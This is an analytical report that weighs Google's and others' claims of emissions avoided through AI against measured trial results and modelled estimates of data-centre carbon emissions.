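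The 6 Mt is therefore a forecast of what panels installed in 2024 will save by about 2049. In 2024, all the installations that Google had counted since 2022 saved 0.6 Mt, and only that amount went into the 26 Mt total. In a profile of Google's Kate Brandt, the trade publication Trellis reported that the tool had contributed to cutting emissions by 6 million tonnes "in 2024", which is ten times too high.

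The arithmetic is sound, and Google calls the result conservative because its permit data covers only about 300 US jurisdictions and it doesn't extrapolate to the rest. But the calculation doesn't account for how many householders would have bought panels without the API. Several leading solar design programs use the API, so a householder who has already decided to go solar can trigger a look-up by asking for a quote, and then get a permit. Google would count that roof even if the API had no influence on the decision.

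To find the API's effect, someone would have to compare sales with and without it. If 10 of every 100 quotes led to a sale before installers had the API and 11 did afterwards, the API caused one sale in 11, or 9%. Google says customers report higher conversion rates, which is evidence of some effect, but it gives no number. The API might also only make installations happen sooner. If every installation happened three months earlier and nothing else changed, the gain would be at most three months of output out of 300, or 1%.

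Google Earth Pro has the same problem on a larger scale. The table shows the 2024 figures if the two tools caused all, a tenth or a hundredth of the solar and wind output credited to them. The lower shares are illustrative, since nobody has published a measurement.

| Share caused by the tools | Solar API, 25-year figure (Mt) | Solar API, 2024 (Mt) | Google Earth Pro, 2024 (Mt) | All five products, 2024 (Mt) |
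|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0.6 | 15 | 26.7 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 11.3 |

Google put its own 2024 emissions at 11.5 Mt. Its products saved more than twice that much if the two mapping tools get full credit, but slightly less than 11.5 Mt if they get 1%. The comparison depends mostly on how much credit those tools should get, which Google hasn't measured.

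### Several claims to one saving

Google, the firm whose design software called the API, the installer, the panel manufacturer and the householders could each claim the same 6 Mt of avoided emissions from the solar panels. Their claims would then add up to 30 Mt, five times what the panels save.

Splitting the credit is hard because the panels depend on both the householder's money and an installer. The householder and the installer are each responsible for the whole saving, in the sense that it would disappear if either dropped out. Their causal shares therefore don't have to add up to 100%. The parties could agree on percentages that do, but the split would be a convention.

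Overlapping claims do little harm unless someone adds them together, so they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to test the net-benefit claim by totalling what technology companies report.

The overlap can also occur within one company. If Google signs a power purchase agreement with a wind farm whose developer used Google Earth Pro, the wind farm lowers Google's market-based emissions and could also count towards the savings that Google says it enabled.

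A company can't subtract the emissions it helps others avoid from its own. Suppose a power company's emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 90 because its customers fit solar panels, and the company that made the software for planning the installations emits 5 tonnes. Together they emit 95 tonnes. If the software company subtracts the 10 tonnes it helped avoid, it reports −5, and the two companies' reports add up to 85. That total is 10 tonnes too low because the power company's figure already includes the reduction.

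### "Roughly three times Google's own emissions"

Google puts its avoided emissions beside its own emissions without subtracting one from the other. For example, Brandt (2026) called the 41 Mt "roughly three times Google's own emissions" in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. But a reader can easily do the subtraction and conclude that Google is good for the climate on balance.

The ratio also depends on what counts as Google's own emissions. Brandt used Google's "ambition-based" footprint, which leaves out part of the supply chain and subtracts emissions for some clean-energy purchases that the usual accounting standard does not yet recognise. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists all of Alphabet's reported emissions for 2025, which come to 18.8 Mt with market-based figures for electricity. That total gives a ratio of 2.2.

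Even then, Google uses different electricity rules for avoided emissions and for its own. When a Nest owner in the United States saves a kilowatt-hour, Google counts the emissions of the power plants that would have supplied it, but when one of its data centres uses a kilowatt-hour, the market-based figure can be zero. Location-based figures for Google's own electricity would treat the two more alike. They raise Alphabet's total to about 31 Mt and lower the ratio to 1.3, before any adjustment for Google Earth.

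No auditor has checked the 41 Mt. Ernst & Young gave Alphabet's emissions, energy and water figures a limited review, which is much less thorough than a full examination, and expressed no conclusion on anything else in the environmental report. Google states in its notes on individual products that nobody has independently verified the data. It quotes Alexis Abramson, dean of the Columbia Climate School, whose "initial review" suggested that the Solar API method follows established practice, but her comment doesn't verify the result.

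### Why companies publish these figures

Companies have a good reason to count avoided emissions. A firm that makes heat pumps emits more when it sells more of them, so an inventory of its own emissions rises even if the heat pumps reduce emissions elsewhere. The same is true of software that saves fuel. Estimates for each product can also help a company decide where to assign its engineers. By Google's figures, Nest thermostats avoided about 2,800 times as many emissions in one year as Green Light did in 2024.

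Google has also been fairly open about the weaknesses. It describes the contribution it counts toward its 1 Gt aim as "inherently difficult and imprecise to measure". It warned in its *2023 Environmental Report* that cutting emissions in one area can sometimes increase them in another, and that such effects are hard to control for. The criticisms above are possible only because Google published its methods.

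Amazon has promoted a 2024 study it commissioned, in which the consultancy Accenture estimated that moving computing work from a customer's own servers to Amazon's data centres could cut the associated emissions by up to 99%. That figure is the potential saving in the most favourable case, whereas Google's is a yearly total. The comparison makes sense for a payroll system that would otherwise run in an office basement, but less sense for training a large AI model, which few customers could do on their own servers.

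### Standards and consumer law

Google (2025) describes the principles for its estimates as "not a new methodology" but an extension of existing guidance. Part of that guidance comes from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a business association. Under its rules, a company should have credible climate targets before it claims avoided emissions, and the product must contribute directly and significantly to the saving. A solar panel easily meets the second condition, but it is much less clear that a map engineers consult while planning a wind farm does.

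The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most large companies use to count their own emissions, allows a company to publish avoided emissions but requires it to report them separately from its inventory. Google reports them separately. The Protocol doesn't prohibit a company from publishing the ratio of the two figures elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has a standard for digital products called L.1480. It requires companies that follow it to count the emissions from making and running a product as well as the savings among its users, and to consider wider consequences such as rebound effects. Google did part of this for contrails. *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, from the newsletter The Heart of Tech, points out that Google disclosed 380 tonnes of emissions from the model's computing alongside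 the 3,000 tonnes it saved, and argues that the company's other claims should meet the same standard. That's a good suggestion, but it wouldn't resolve the main uncertainty in the Google Earth figure, which is how many wind farms developers would have built anyway.

These standards are largely voluntary, but European Union consumer law sets binding limits on environmental claims. Directive 2024/825, whose rules apply from 27 September 2026, bans companies from telling consumers that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions if the claim depends on offsetting. It also restricts vague claims such as "eco-friendly", and requires companies that make promises about future environmental performance to publish a detailed plan and have an independent expert check it regularly.

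The directive covers marketing to consumers, so it probably doesn't apply to a table in a report for investors. It doesn't mention avoided emissions, and lawyers could argue about whether using them to call a product climate-positive counts as offsetting. An advertisement that called a chatbot good for the climate because Google Maps saves petrol would be risky either way, because EU law prohibited misleading claims even before the directive. If Google used the 1 Gt aim in consumer advertising, the company would also need an independently checked plan for reaching it.

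## What trials and deployments have measured

Google's 41 Mt, like most company totals, compares what people did with something that nobody observed. For a few uses of AI, researchers have set up a real comparison, and their results range from a large saving to none. From strongest to weakest, the evidence consists of:

1. *Randomised trials*, in which chance decides who gets the AI. With enough participants the groups should be alike in other respects, so a clear difference between them is probably due to the AI.
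2. *Before-and-after measurements*, in which someone reads a meter or a satellite image before and after the change. The readings are real, but the weather or the economy may have changed too.
3. *Modelled estimates*, which apply an assumed or borrowed saving to real usage.
4. *Vendor statements*, in which a seller or consultant reports a result with too little detail for anyone to check.

### Flights that avoid contrails

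Contrails are clouds of ice that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air. Those that persist can trap heat, especially at night. *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* (Armada and Vogler, 2026) estimates that contrails account for about a third of aviation's total climate impact. A pilot can often avoid making one by flying slightly higher or lower, and Google has trained a model on satellite images to predict where this is worth doing.

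The first test with American Airlines, in 2023, was small. Pilots flew 70 flights over six months, and those who used the predictions formed 54% fewer contrails by distance, according to The Business Travel Magazine. Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, then reported a randomised trial that ran from January to May 2025. It worked as follows:

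1. Every two or three weeks, a random draw put each of the airline's participating US–Europe routes into a treatment group or a control group. Only eastbound flights took part, and most flew at night.
2. Starting about a day before departure, software forecast the warming from each flight's contrails. Flights below 10 tonnes of CO2e dropped out, which left 1,232 in the treatment group and 1,172 in the control group.
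3. For treatment flights, the dispatcher (who plans the route on the ground) saw an extra plan that avoided contrails, and was free to ignore it.
4. After the trial, an algorithm matched the contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

| Treatment flights | Number | Fewer contrails than the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1% to 20.3% |
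| Dispatcher chose the avoidance plan | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7% to 46.0% |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1% to 75.3% |

Avoiding contrails did not measurably increase fuel use. Most of the researchers worked for Google, the airline or their partners, but they fixed the dates and the three groups in advance and didn't look at the satellite results until the trial was over.

Only the first row is a randomised comparison, because dispatchers and crews decided which flights ended up in the other two. Dispatchers said they used the avoidance plans less when they were busy. Storms and turbulence keep dispatchers busy and may also affect contrails, so the 112 flights could have differed from the rest even without avoidance. To check for this, Sankar and colleagues compared the contrails forecast for each flown route with those forecast for the plan the software would otherwise have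 produced, and found a 49% reduction.

Even the 11.6% may be too high. The 190 flights with avoidance plans were 15% of the treatment group and, before any adjustment for aircraft type, formed 36% fewer contrails than the control group. That lowers the whole group's contrails by only about 5.6%. The rest of the reduction came from flights on ordinary plans and was most likely due to chance. The researchers also calculated statistical significance as if they had randomized each flight separately, although they randomized by route. Flights on one route in the same fortnight share much of their weather, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the table shows.

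### From 112 flights to an industry

The 62% reduction in contrails is a real result. If contrails cause a third of aviation's climate impact, achieving that reduction everywhere would cut the impact by about 21%. An 11.6% reduction in contrails would cut it by about 4%, and the 5.6% reduction that the avoidance plans can account for would cut it by about 2%.

The three results can't be applied directly to other flights, because the trial left out flights with little forecast warming and took place mostly at night, when contrails do the most harm. Anyone who applies the 62% figure to the whole industry assumes that every dispatcher will choose the plan, every crew will fly it, and a daytime flight over Spain could avoid as much warming as a night flight over the Atlantic.

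Better software could quickly fix some of this and would probably raise the share of flights that take part. The airline's tools for following the standard Atlantic tracks didn't work with the avoidance plans, and dispatchers had no side view to show them why a plan changed altitude.

Contrail avoidance is not yet routine. American Airlines had not made it part of normal flight planning when Newsday reported the results. Cathay Pacific has since flown more than 80 flights on routes planned to avoid contrails, and Google estimates that their contrail warming was about 40% lower. However, Armada and Vogler describe no control group, and one route, Hong Kong to Singapore, accounted for over half of the reduction.

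A British trial, Operation Blue Skies, will test whether the idea works when dispatchers have no choice. Air traffic controllers will tell some flights over the eastern North Atlantic to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet, on 20 to 40 days in each of the next two winters. About 10,000 flights will pass through the airspace during the tests, and hundreds will change course (McDermott, *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths*, 2026). The programme costs £5 million, about half of it from the UK's Department for Transport (University of Cambridge, *Operation Blue Skies takes off*, 2026).

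### Smart thermostats in homes and shops

Thermostats have had more independent scrutiny than any other product in Google's total. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analysed two randomised trials with 1,385 Californian households. Half were offered a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat, and the other half kept their existing thermostats. The researchers tracked both groups' metered electricity and gas use through 2012 and 2013.

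Engineering forecasts for homes like these predicted savings of 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas. The measured effects were a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.70% rise in gas use, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. In 2019 manufacturers advertised much larger savings, with Ecobee claiming up to 23% on heating and cooling costs and Nest claiming 10% to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling. The advertised figures are higher partly because they cover only heating and cooling, which are a fraction of a home's energy use. But the engineering forecasts covered total use, and they also predicted savings that the measurements did not find.

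In the thermostat logs, households overrode their programmed temperature 1.7 times a day on average, usually to a setting that used more energy. This may explain the result, because forecasters had assumed that people would programme the device well and leave it alone.

These were early thermostats from one manufacturer, so the result doesn't prove that a current Nest saves nothing. Brandon and colleagues mention two better-designed industry studies with savings of roughly 1% to 6%. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a newer trial of 2,133 Ontario households that already had Ecobee thermostats and paid more for electricity at busy times. In August 2019, Ecobee encouraged a random 1,319 of them to turn on a feature that cools the house early and lets it warm up slightly when power is expensive.

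The feature saved an estimated 1.6 to 2.2 kWh per household per day, based on how long the air conditioner ran. People seldom overrode it, and few turned it off later. The two trials are compatible because the California saving depended on what owners did with a new device, while in Ontario the software changed the temperature by itself and the price of electricity gave people a reason to let it. But the Ontario figure covers part of one summer and applies to homes with air conditioning and variable prices, so it can't be multiplied by 365 to get an annual saving.

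A study of business premises found larger savings but had a weaker design. Evergreen Economics' *PGE Commercial Smart Thermostat Pilot Evaluation* (2022) reports that sites in a utility-run scheme in Oregon showed savings of 13.7% of electricity at 182 sites and 11.8% of gas at 153. The evaluators compared each site's bills before and after installation, and for most sites the later period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. They adjusted for this, but had no comparison group of businesses without the thermostats. Staff at Energy Trust of Oregon, which funded part of the scheme, concluded that they couldn't be certain how much of the saving came from thermostats and how much from shorter opening hours, and planned another study.

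Even a small bias can obscure an effect of this size. *The Uniform Methods Project*, a set of US protocols for evaluating energy programmes, warns that an error of 2% of a home's electricity matters little when measuring savings from a full renovation but a great deal for a thermostat. People who buy smart thermostats may be more interested in saving energy than their neighbours, and that difference alone could produce an error that large.

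Google Nest agrees that the best evidence comes from homes' actual energy use, but says it has no access to customers' utility data and relies on studies by others. Its savings figure, which makes up a large part of Google's total, is therefore a modelled estimate.

### Cooling plants and office buildings

The best-known example of AI saving energy is in Google's data centres. In 2016 the company announced that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40% and total overhead by 15%. These are Google's own figures, illustrated with a graph of one typical day of testing. The saving is smaller as a share of all the electricity a site uses. At a site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.10, overhead is 0.10 of every 1.10 units of electricity, so cutting it by 15% saves 1.4% of the total.

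Later work applied a similar approach to other people's buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment with Trane Technologies, a cooling equipment maker, that used *reinforcement learning*, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. In this experiment, a lower energy bill for the chillers earned a better score. The software recommended settings and handed control back to the ordinary system when it had no safe option. In live comparisons with the existing controls, it saved 13% at a mixed-use commercial building and 9% at a university.

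That is good evidence that the method works, but it comes from only two sites, and according to the survey, the experiments don't amount to a broad or lasting rollout. The saving is also a share of the energy used to chill water, which is only part of what a building uses. The IEA's adoption case assumes that better control saves about 10% of a building's total energy, which is more than 10% of the energy its chillers use.

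Another live test improved temperature control but did not save energy. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), Silvestri and colleagues ran a learned controller in a building for a two-month cooling season. It kept temperatures 68% closer to target than the best conventional controller and used no more energy. Occupants may well prefer that to a lower bill, but it is not a cut in emissions.

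Researchers often test a few rooms and report the saving for those rooms, which creates a subtler problem. If software lets one room get colder, heat flows in through the walls from the rooms next door, and their heating has to work harder. In Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, the error has a simple form. When energy prices change slowly, the overestimate divided by the true saving is

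*e* = *α*₁₂ ÷ *α*₁₀

where *α*₁₂ is how easily heat passes between the test room and its neighbours, and *α*₁₀ is how easily it passes between the test room and the outdoors. For a room with no outside walls, *α*₁₀ is zero and the entire apparent saving is an illusion.

In one simulated example, a small building in Indiana was heated through five cold days. Smart control of one quarter of the floor space cut that part's heating cost from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. The rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat, so the owner saved only $0.62 overall, or 6% of the controlled part's original heating cost. Of 80 published demonstrations in commercial buildings, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly corrected for added heating costs elsewhere in the building. The size of the error depends on the walls, so it may not be threefold in those studies,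 but averaging their results is likely to overstate the savings.

### Methane leaks found and methane leaks repaired

The clearest cases of AI contributing to large emissions cuts involve methane. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which searches satellite images for big leaks and notifies the government and company responsible. AI models flag likely plumes, and analysts check every one. In UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), UNEP says the models let its analysts process 12 to 15 times more data and flagged 80% to 85% of confirmed leaks before a human did.

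Detecting a leak doesn't ensure that anyone repairs it. By June 2026 the system had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries and contributed to just over 40 verified repairs or similar fixes in 10 of them, according to UNEP (2026). That is fewer than one fix per 100 alerts, although several alerts can concern the same leak. The response rate was only 13%, which New Energy World explains is the share of sources UNEP sent alerts about for which it received a reply. A response means that somebody investigated and sent information back, not necessarily that they repaired the leak.

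The fixes are well documented. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) includes satellite images from before and after fixes at sites in Libya, Argentina, Oman and Azerbaijan. It also describes how the operator of an offshore complex in Azerbaijan installed pipes to recover gas from two of the sources within weeks. The images are observations of the sites rather than models of them, though an image with no visible plume can't rule out a leak that is too small to see or that stops and starts.

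UNEP's press release, carried by UNRIC, equates the climate benefit of these repairs with a year's emissions from nearly 24 million cars. But the underlying report, as quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *AI for a cooler planet* (2026), uses the same number of cars to describe the estimated 1.2 Mt of methane that the leaks had released "before they were mitigated".

A repair prevents only the emissions that would have come after it. If a well leaks 10,000 tonnes a year for ten years before an alert leads to its repair, and would otherwise have leaked for another two, the alert prevents 20,000 tonnes. The 100,000 tonnes released before the repair are not a saving, and UNEP's 1.2 Mt is a total of such earlier emissions. The comparison with cars also uses methane's warming over 20 years, when it is more than 80 times as strong as carbon dioxide. Over a century, the usual basis for CO2e, the equivalent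 is fewer than 9 million cars.

An annual estimate is possible for one repair, of a decades-old leak in Algeria. UNEP says that fixing it had the same near-term effect as taking half a million cars off the road each year. Using the conversion in UNEP's press release, that is 25,000 tonnes of methane a year, or about 0.75 Mt CO2e a year based on warming over a century. The leak had lasted so long that it very probably would not have been fixed without the alert, but the result also depended on satellites, analysts and a repair crew, not just the AI.

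Far more methane could be cut. According to Altiorem's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), satellites detected over 5 Mt from large leaks in 2025, which is about 150 Mt CO2e. UNEP wants governments and companies to respond to 80% of satellite alerts by 2030. To raise the response rate, IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* recommends mostly administrative steps: naming an official to receive each alert, giving regulators legal power to demand a repair, and completing the most urgent cases within 30 days. Each of these steps would help more than better image recognition.

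### Traffic lights, routes and power grids

For three of the most familiar examples, nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of the emissions saved.

Google's Green Light uses Google Maps data to recommend new timings for traffic signals. Google Research says "early numbers" indicate a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions. The stops figure comes from Google's own comparison of traffic before and after changes in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, and the emissions figure comes from a model. Google reported that Green Light has since spread to 18 cities, with 114 junctions in Boston. Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026 that will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. A city could test the claim cheaply by changing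 the signal timings at a random half of the junctions first.

Google's far larger figure for fuel-efficient routing, just over 3 Mt in 2025, is based on predicted fuel use. The company could run an experiment here too, by withholding the suggestion from a random sample of drivers and comparing the distances, speeds and gradients of the trips each group actually drove. This would also show how many drivers already take the better route.

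The emissions savings from AI forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand are harder to measure, because a grid operator can't run the same day twice, once with the AI forecast and once without. The operator can measure how much more accurate the forecast is, but converting that accuracy to tonnes of emissions avoided requires a model of which power stations would otherwise have run. Better forecasts very likely save fuel, since an operator who trusts the forecast can keep fewer gas plants running in reserve, but nobody has measured how much they save worldwide.

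### Documented tonnes beside the potential

Few of these studies report results in tonnes per year, so some of the figures below are calculated from their data. In the contrail trial, estimated warming fell by 1.28 million joules per metre flown. Over 1,232 flights of about 5,000 km each, that is about 2,300 tonnes of CO2e at the trial's conversion rate of 3.36 trillion joules per tonne. The Oregon thermostats saved about 860 tonnes a year if the evaluators' percentages are right and the electricity had average US emissions.

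| Use of AI | Type of evidence | Saving (Mt CO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrail avoidance, American Airlines | Randomised trial, with modelled warming | 0.002, during 17 weeks |
| Smart thermostats, California | Randomised trial | None detected |
| Automated thermostats, Ontario | Randomised trial | Under 0.001 |
| Chiller control, two sites | Live comparison with existing controls | No figure in tonnes |
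| Methane alerts, Algerian leak | Before and after | 0.75 |
| Methane alerts, about 40 other fixes | Before and after | No annual figure |
| Commercial thermostats, Oregon | Before and after, no comparison group | 0.001 |
| Nest thermostats worldwide, 2025 | Modelled by Google from other studies | About 9.4 |
| Fuel-efficient routing, 2025 | Modelled by Google | Just over 3 |
| Green Light, 2025 | Modelled by Google from a sample | 0.013 |
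| Process control at one steelworks | Statement by BCG | 0.23 |
| **IEA's Widespread Adoption Case, 2035** | **Potential estimate** | **1,400 (CO2 only)** |

The measured savings add up to about 0.75 Mt a year, or 0.05% of the IEA's 1,400 Mt potential, and nearly all of them come from fixing one methane leak in Algeria. Accepting every company estimate in the table brings the total to about 13 Mt, or 1%. If every other methane fix saved as much as Algeria's, the total would still be only about 3%. Strictly, methane and contrails shouldn't count towards the 1,400 Mt, because the IEA's figure covers only carbon dioxide from industry, transport and buildings.

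The IEA's figure is for 2035 and assumes wider use of AI than today, so a large gap is expected for now. Some of the gap also reflects missing measurements, because many factories and grid operators use machine learning without publishing what it saves. Their savings could be many times the total in the table. For the Californian thermostats, however, researchers read the meters for 18 months and did not find the predicted saving.

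## What data centres emit now and are projected to emit

Nobody meters the emissions of the world's data centres, so this side of the comparison also consists of calculations, though simpler ones than the estimates of savings:

*emissions = grid electricity × emissions per unit + fuel burned in on-site generators + making the chips and buildings*

For a typical site on today's grids the first term is the largest, and it is the only one that most published totals include.

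### The world total

In the central projection of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, data centres' electricity use roughly doubles from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. The agency bases this on past and forecast server shipments. AI-focused sites account for about two-thirds of the growth and use 465 TWh by 2030, nearly half the total. Investment has boomed since the agency's 2025 report, but the agency has barely changed its 2030 figure. Developers wait two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines, and high-end memory chips are scarce.

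Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, which produced the 180 Mt of CO2 given in the 2025 report. In its Base Case, IEA projects that their emissions will rise by almost 80% by 2030, to roughly 320 Mt, and its 2026 update puts them at around 350 Mt in 2035. IEA (2025) projects about 500 Mt in 2035, or 1.5% of energy-related emissions, in its Lift-Off Case, which assumes that people adopt AI faster and that the bottlenecks clear.

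Electricity use more than doubles between 2024 and 2030 in the Base Case, but emissions don't, because the agency expects grids to get cleaner. Its figures imply about 430 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 340 in 2030. A United Nations report, as summarised in WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, puts emissions at 189 Mt from 448 TWh in 2025 and 399 Mt from 935 TWh in 2030, so emissions per kilowatt-hour hardly change. The two projections for 2030 nearly agree on electricity use, and the gap of about 75 Mt in emissions comes from their assumptions about power stations.

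The IEA's totals leave out backup generators. They also leave out the making of chips, steel and cement, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out. But they cover all computing, not just AI.

### 403 large data centres in the United States

The most detailed count of individual sites comes from Harvard's school of public health and appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. It covers 403 *hyperscale* data centres, the largest class, which mostly belong to or serve the big cloud companies. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) gives a central estimate of 25.7 Mt of CO2 between May 2024 and April 2025, about as much as Denmark emits. Some American reports, such as PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026), give the same amount in US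 short tons, as 28.3 million.

A preprint from June 2026 sets out the method, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took a list of 675 sites from a commercial data provider, checked it against satellite images, and kept the 403 for which they could establish the floor area.
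2. They found the maximum power each site can draw, which averages 39.9 megawatts. For six sites with no figure, they had a model predict it from floor area, climate and region.
3. They assumed that sites draw 58% of their maximum on average: 403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 58% = 82 TWh.
4. They assigned each site to its regional grid and shared its demand among the power plants there in proportion to output. A coal plant that generates 10% of a region's electricity supplies 10% of each data centre's.
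5. They multiplied by the plants' emissions. In the published version this gives 82 TWh × 314 g per kWh = 25.7 Mt.

Step 3 is the largest acknowledged uncertainty, because operators don't publish how close to maximum their sites run. A range of 48% to 70% of the maximum gives 68 to 99 TWh of electricity use and 21 to 31 Mt of emissions. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity, including 38% from gas and 15% from coal.

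Step 5 changed a great deal between June and November. The preprint gave 45 Mt for the same sites, electricity and fuel mix. It put emissions at 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, 48% above the US average, and placed 90% of the demand in regions dirtier than average. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) reports that the published study's figure is 314 grams, below a US average of 348. The published study places only about a quarter of the demand in dirtier regions.

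The lower figure fits the fuel mix much better. Gas plants emit roughly 420 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal plants roughly 1,000, so 38% gas and 15% coal come to about 310 grams. The preprint calls its regional rates "combustion" intensities, so the researchers probably divided each region's emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants alone, then applied the result to all the electricity, including nuclear and wind. They have since replaced the 45 Mt figure and the numbers behind the claim that big data centres sit on unusually dirty grids.

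An older preprint from the same group, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), attributed more than 105 million tons of CO2e to 2,132 US data centres of all kinds. That is roughly 500 to 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate may have the same problem.

Even the corrected figure is well above the last peer-reviewed estimate for hyperscale sites, which was 10.5 Mt in 2018. Emissions rose because electricity use grew from 23 to 82 TWh, although emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by about a third between the two studies. Some of the extra electricity replaced consumption elsewhere, because companies moved work out of their own server rooms. In-house data centres used more than 60% of US server electricity in 2014 and only about 10% in 2023.

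The 403 sites are also far from all of America's data centres. Guidi and colleagues cite an IEA figure of about 200 TWh for national data-centre use in 2024. At 314 grams per kWh, that would mean emissions of 63 Mt. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* gives a higher figure for 2025, about 250 TWh at roughly 2,800 sites.

### How much of it is AI

The Harvard researchers could not separate AI from other computing at individual sites. Alex de Vries-Gao tried to do so worldwide in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025), and estimated that AI systems could be responsible for 32.6 to 79.7 Mt of CO2 in 2025, or 17% to 42% of the UN's total for all data centres. De Vries-Gao says technology companies often disclose too little to work out their data centres' total emissions, let alone AI's share.

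A study led by Cornell University projected that AI servers in the United States alone would emit 24 to 44 Mt of CO2 a year by the end of the decade, equivalent to adding 5 to 10 million cars to American roads (Marshall, 2025, *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*).

These estimates look contradictory in headlines, but most of the disagreement disappears once their scope is clear:

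| Source | What it covers | Period | CO2 (Mt a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, worldwide | 2024 | 180 |
| UN, from WABE | All data centres, worldwide | 2025 | 189 |
| De Vries-Gao | AI systems, worldwide | 2025 | 32.6 to 79.7 |
| Harvard, from Dominici | 403 large US sites, all uses | May 2024 to April 2025 | 25.7 (21 to 31) |
| Cornell, from Marshall | AI servers in the US | By 2030 | 24 to 44 |
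| IEA, Base Case | All data centres, worldwide | 2035 | About 350 |
| IEA, Lift-Off Case | All data centres, worldwide | 2035 | About 500 |

All of these figures are modelled, including those for past years. De Vries-Gao's row is the most useful for the net-benefit claim, because the claim is about AI, but it is also the least certain of the estimates for recent years, with a top figure almost two and a half times its bottom one.

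### What one more data centre causes

The Harvard method shares out the emissions of existing power plants. This gives *average* emissions, which are suited to estimating how much of today's pollution belongs to data centres. Someone deciding whether to build another data centre needs to know its *marginal* emissions, the emissions it would add. Guidi and colleagues also recommend marginal methods for decisions about where and when to run new data centres.

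The two can be far apart. Take a new site that uses 1 TWh a year on a grid that averages 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. The figures below use the same round emission rates for gas and coal as before:

| What supplies the extra electricity | Tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|
| Every plant on the grid, in proportion (the average method) | 350,000 |
| Existing gas plants, which run for more hours | 420,000 |
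| A coal plant that would otherwise have closed | 1,000,000 |
| New wind, solar and batteries that nobody would otherwise have built | Close to 0 |

The answer can also change over time. In the first year, the grid operator can meet the extra demand only by turning up existing plants, usually ones that burn gas or coal. Over ten years, the utility can build a new plant, so emissions depend on whether it chooses gas or solar.

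The IEA expects renewables and gas to lead in supplying the growth in data centres' electricity demand worldwide. It also expects AI data centres to increase demand for gas and coal plants, because wind and solar output varies while data centres run day and night (The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025)). The average method therefore probably understates the emissions that new American data centres cause, at least in their early years.

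Like avoided emissions, marginal emissions can't be measured directly, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. For example, buyers in the United States ordered about 54 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines in 2025, but the IEA could trace only around 10% of this directly to data centres. Another 24 GW went to states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing fast, but those states also added new factories and electric heating, and orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres. Attributing all 54 GW to AI would ignore these other sources of demand, the same mistake as giving one contributor full credit for avoided emissions.

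### Gas generators on site

On-site gas is easier to assign, since the generators exist to run the data centre. The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of it worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. If the generators ran at 60% of capacity on average and emitted 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the emissions would be:

- Low: 15 GW × 8,760 hours × 60% × 0.45 t = 35 Mt a year
- High: 27 GW × 8,760 hours × 60% × 0.45 t = 64 Mt a year

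The agency's own assumptions allow a check. Gas turbines are available only 85% to 95% of the time, so a site without a grid connection needs spares. A 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, to get power as reliable as the grid's. The 15 to 27 GW would therefore serve only 9 to 20 GW of data centres. In its cost calculations the IEA has data centres drawing 70% of their maximum on average, and turbines turning 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, which means about 0.505 tonnes per megawatt-hour. On those numbers:

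- Low: 9 GW × 8,760 hours × 70% × 0.505 t = 28 Mt a year
- High: 20 GW × 8,760 hours × 70% × 0.505 t = 62 Mt a year

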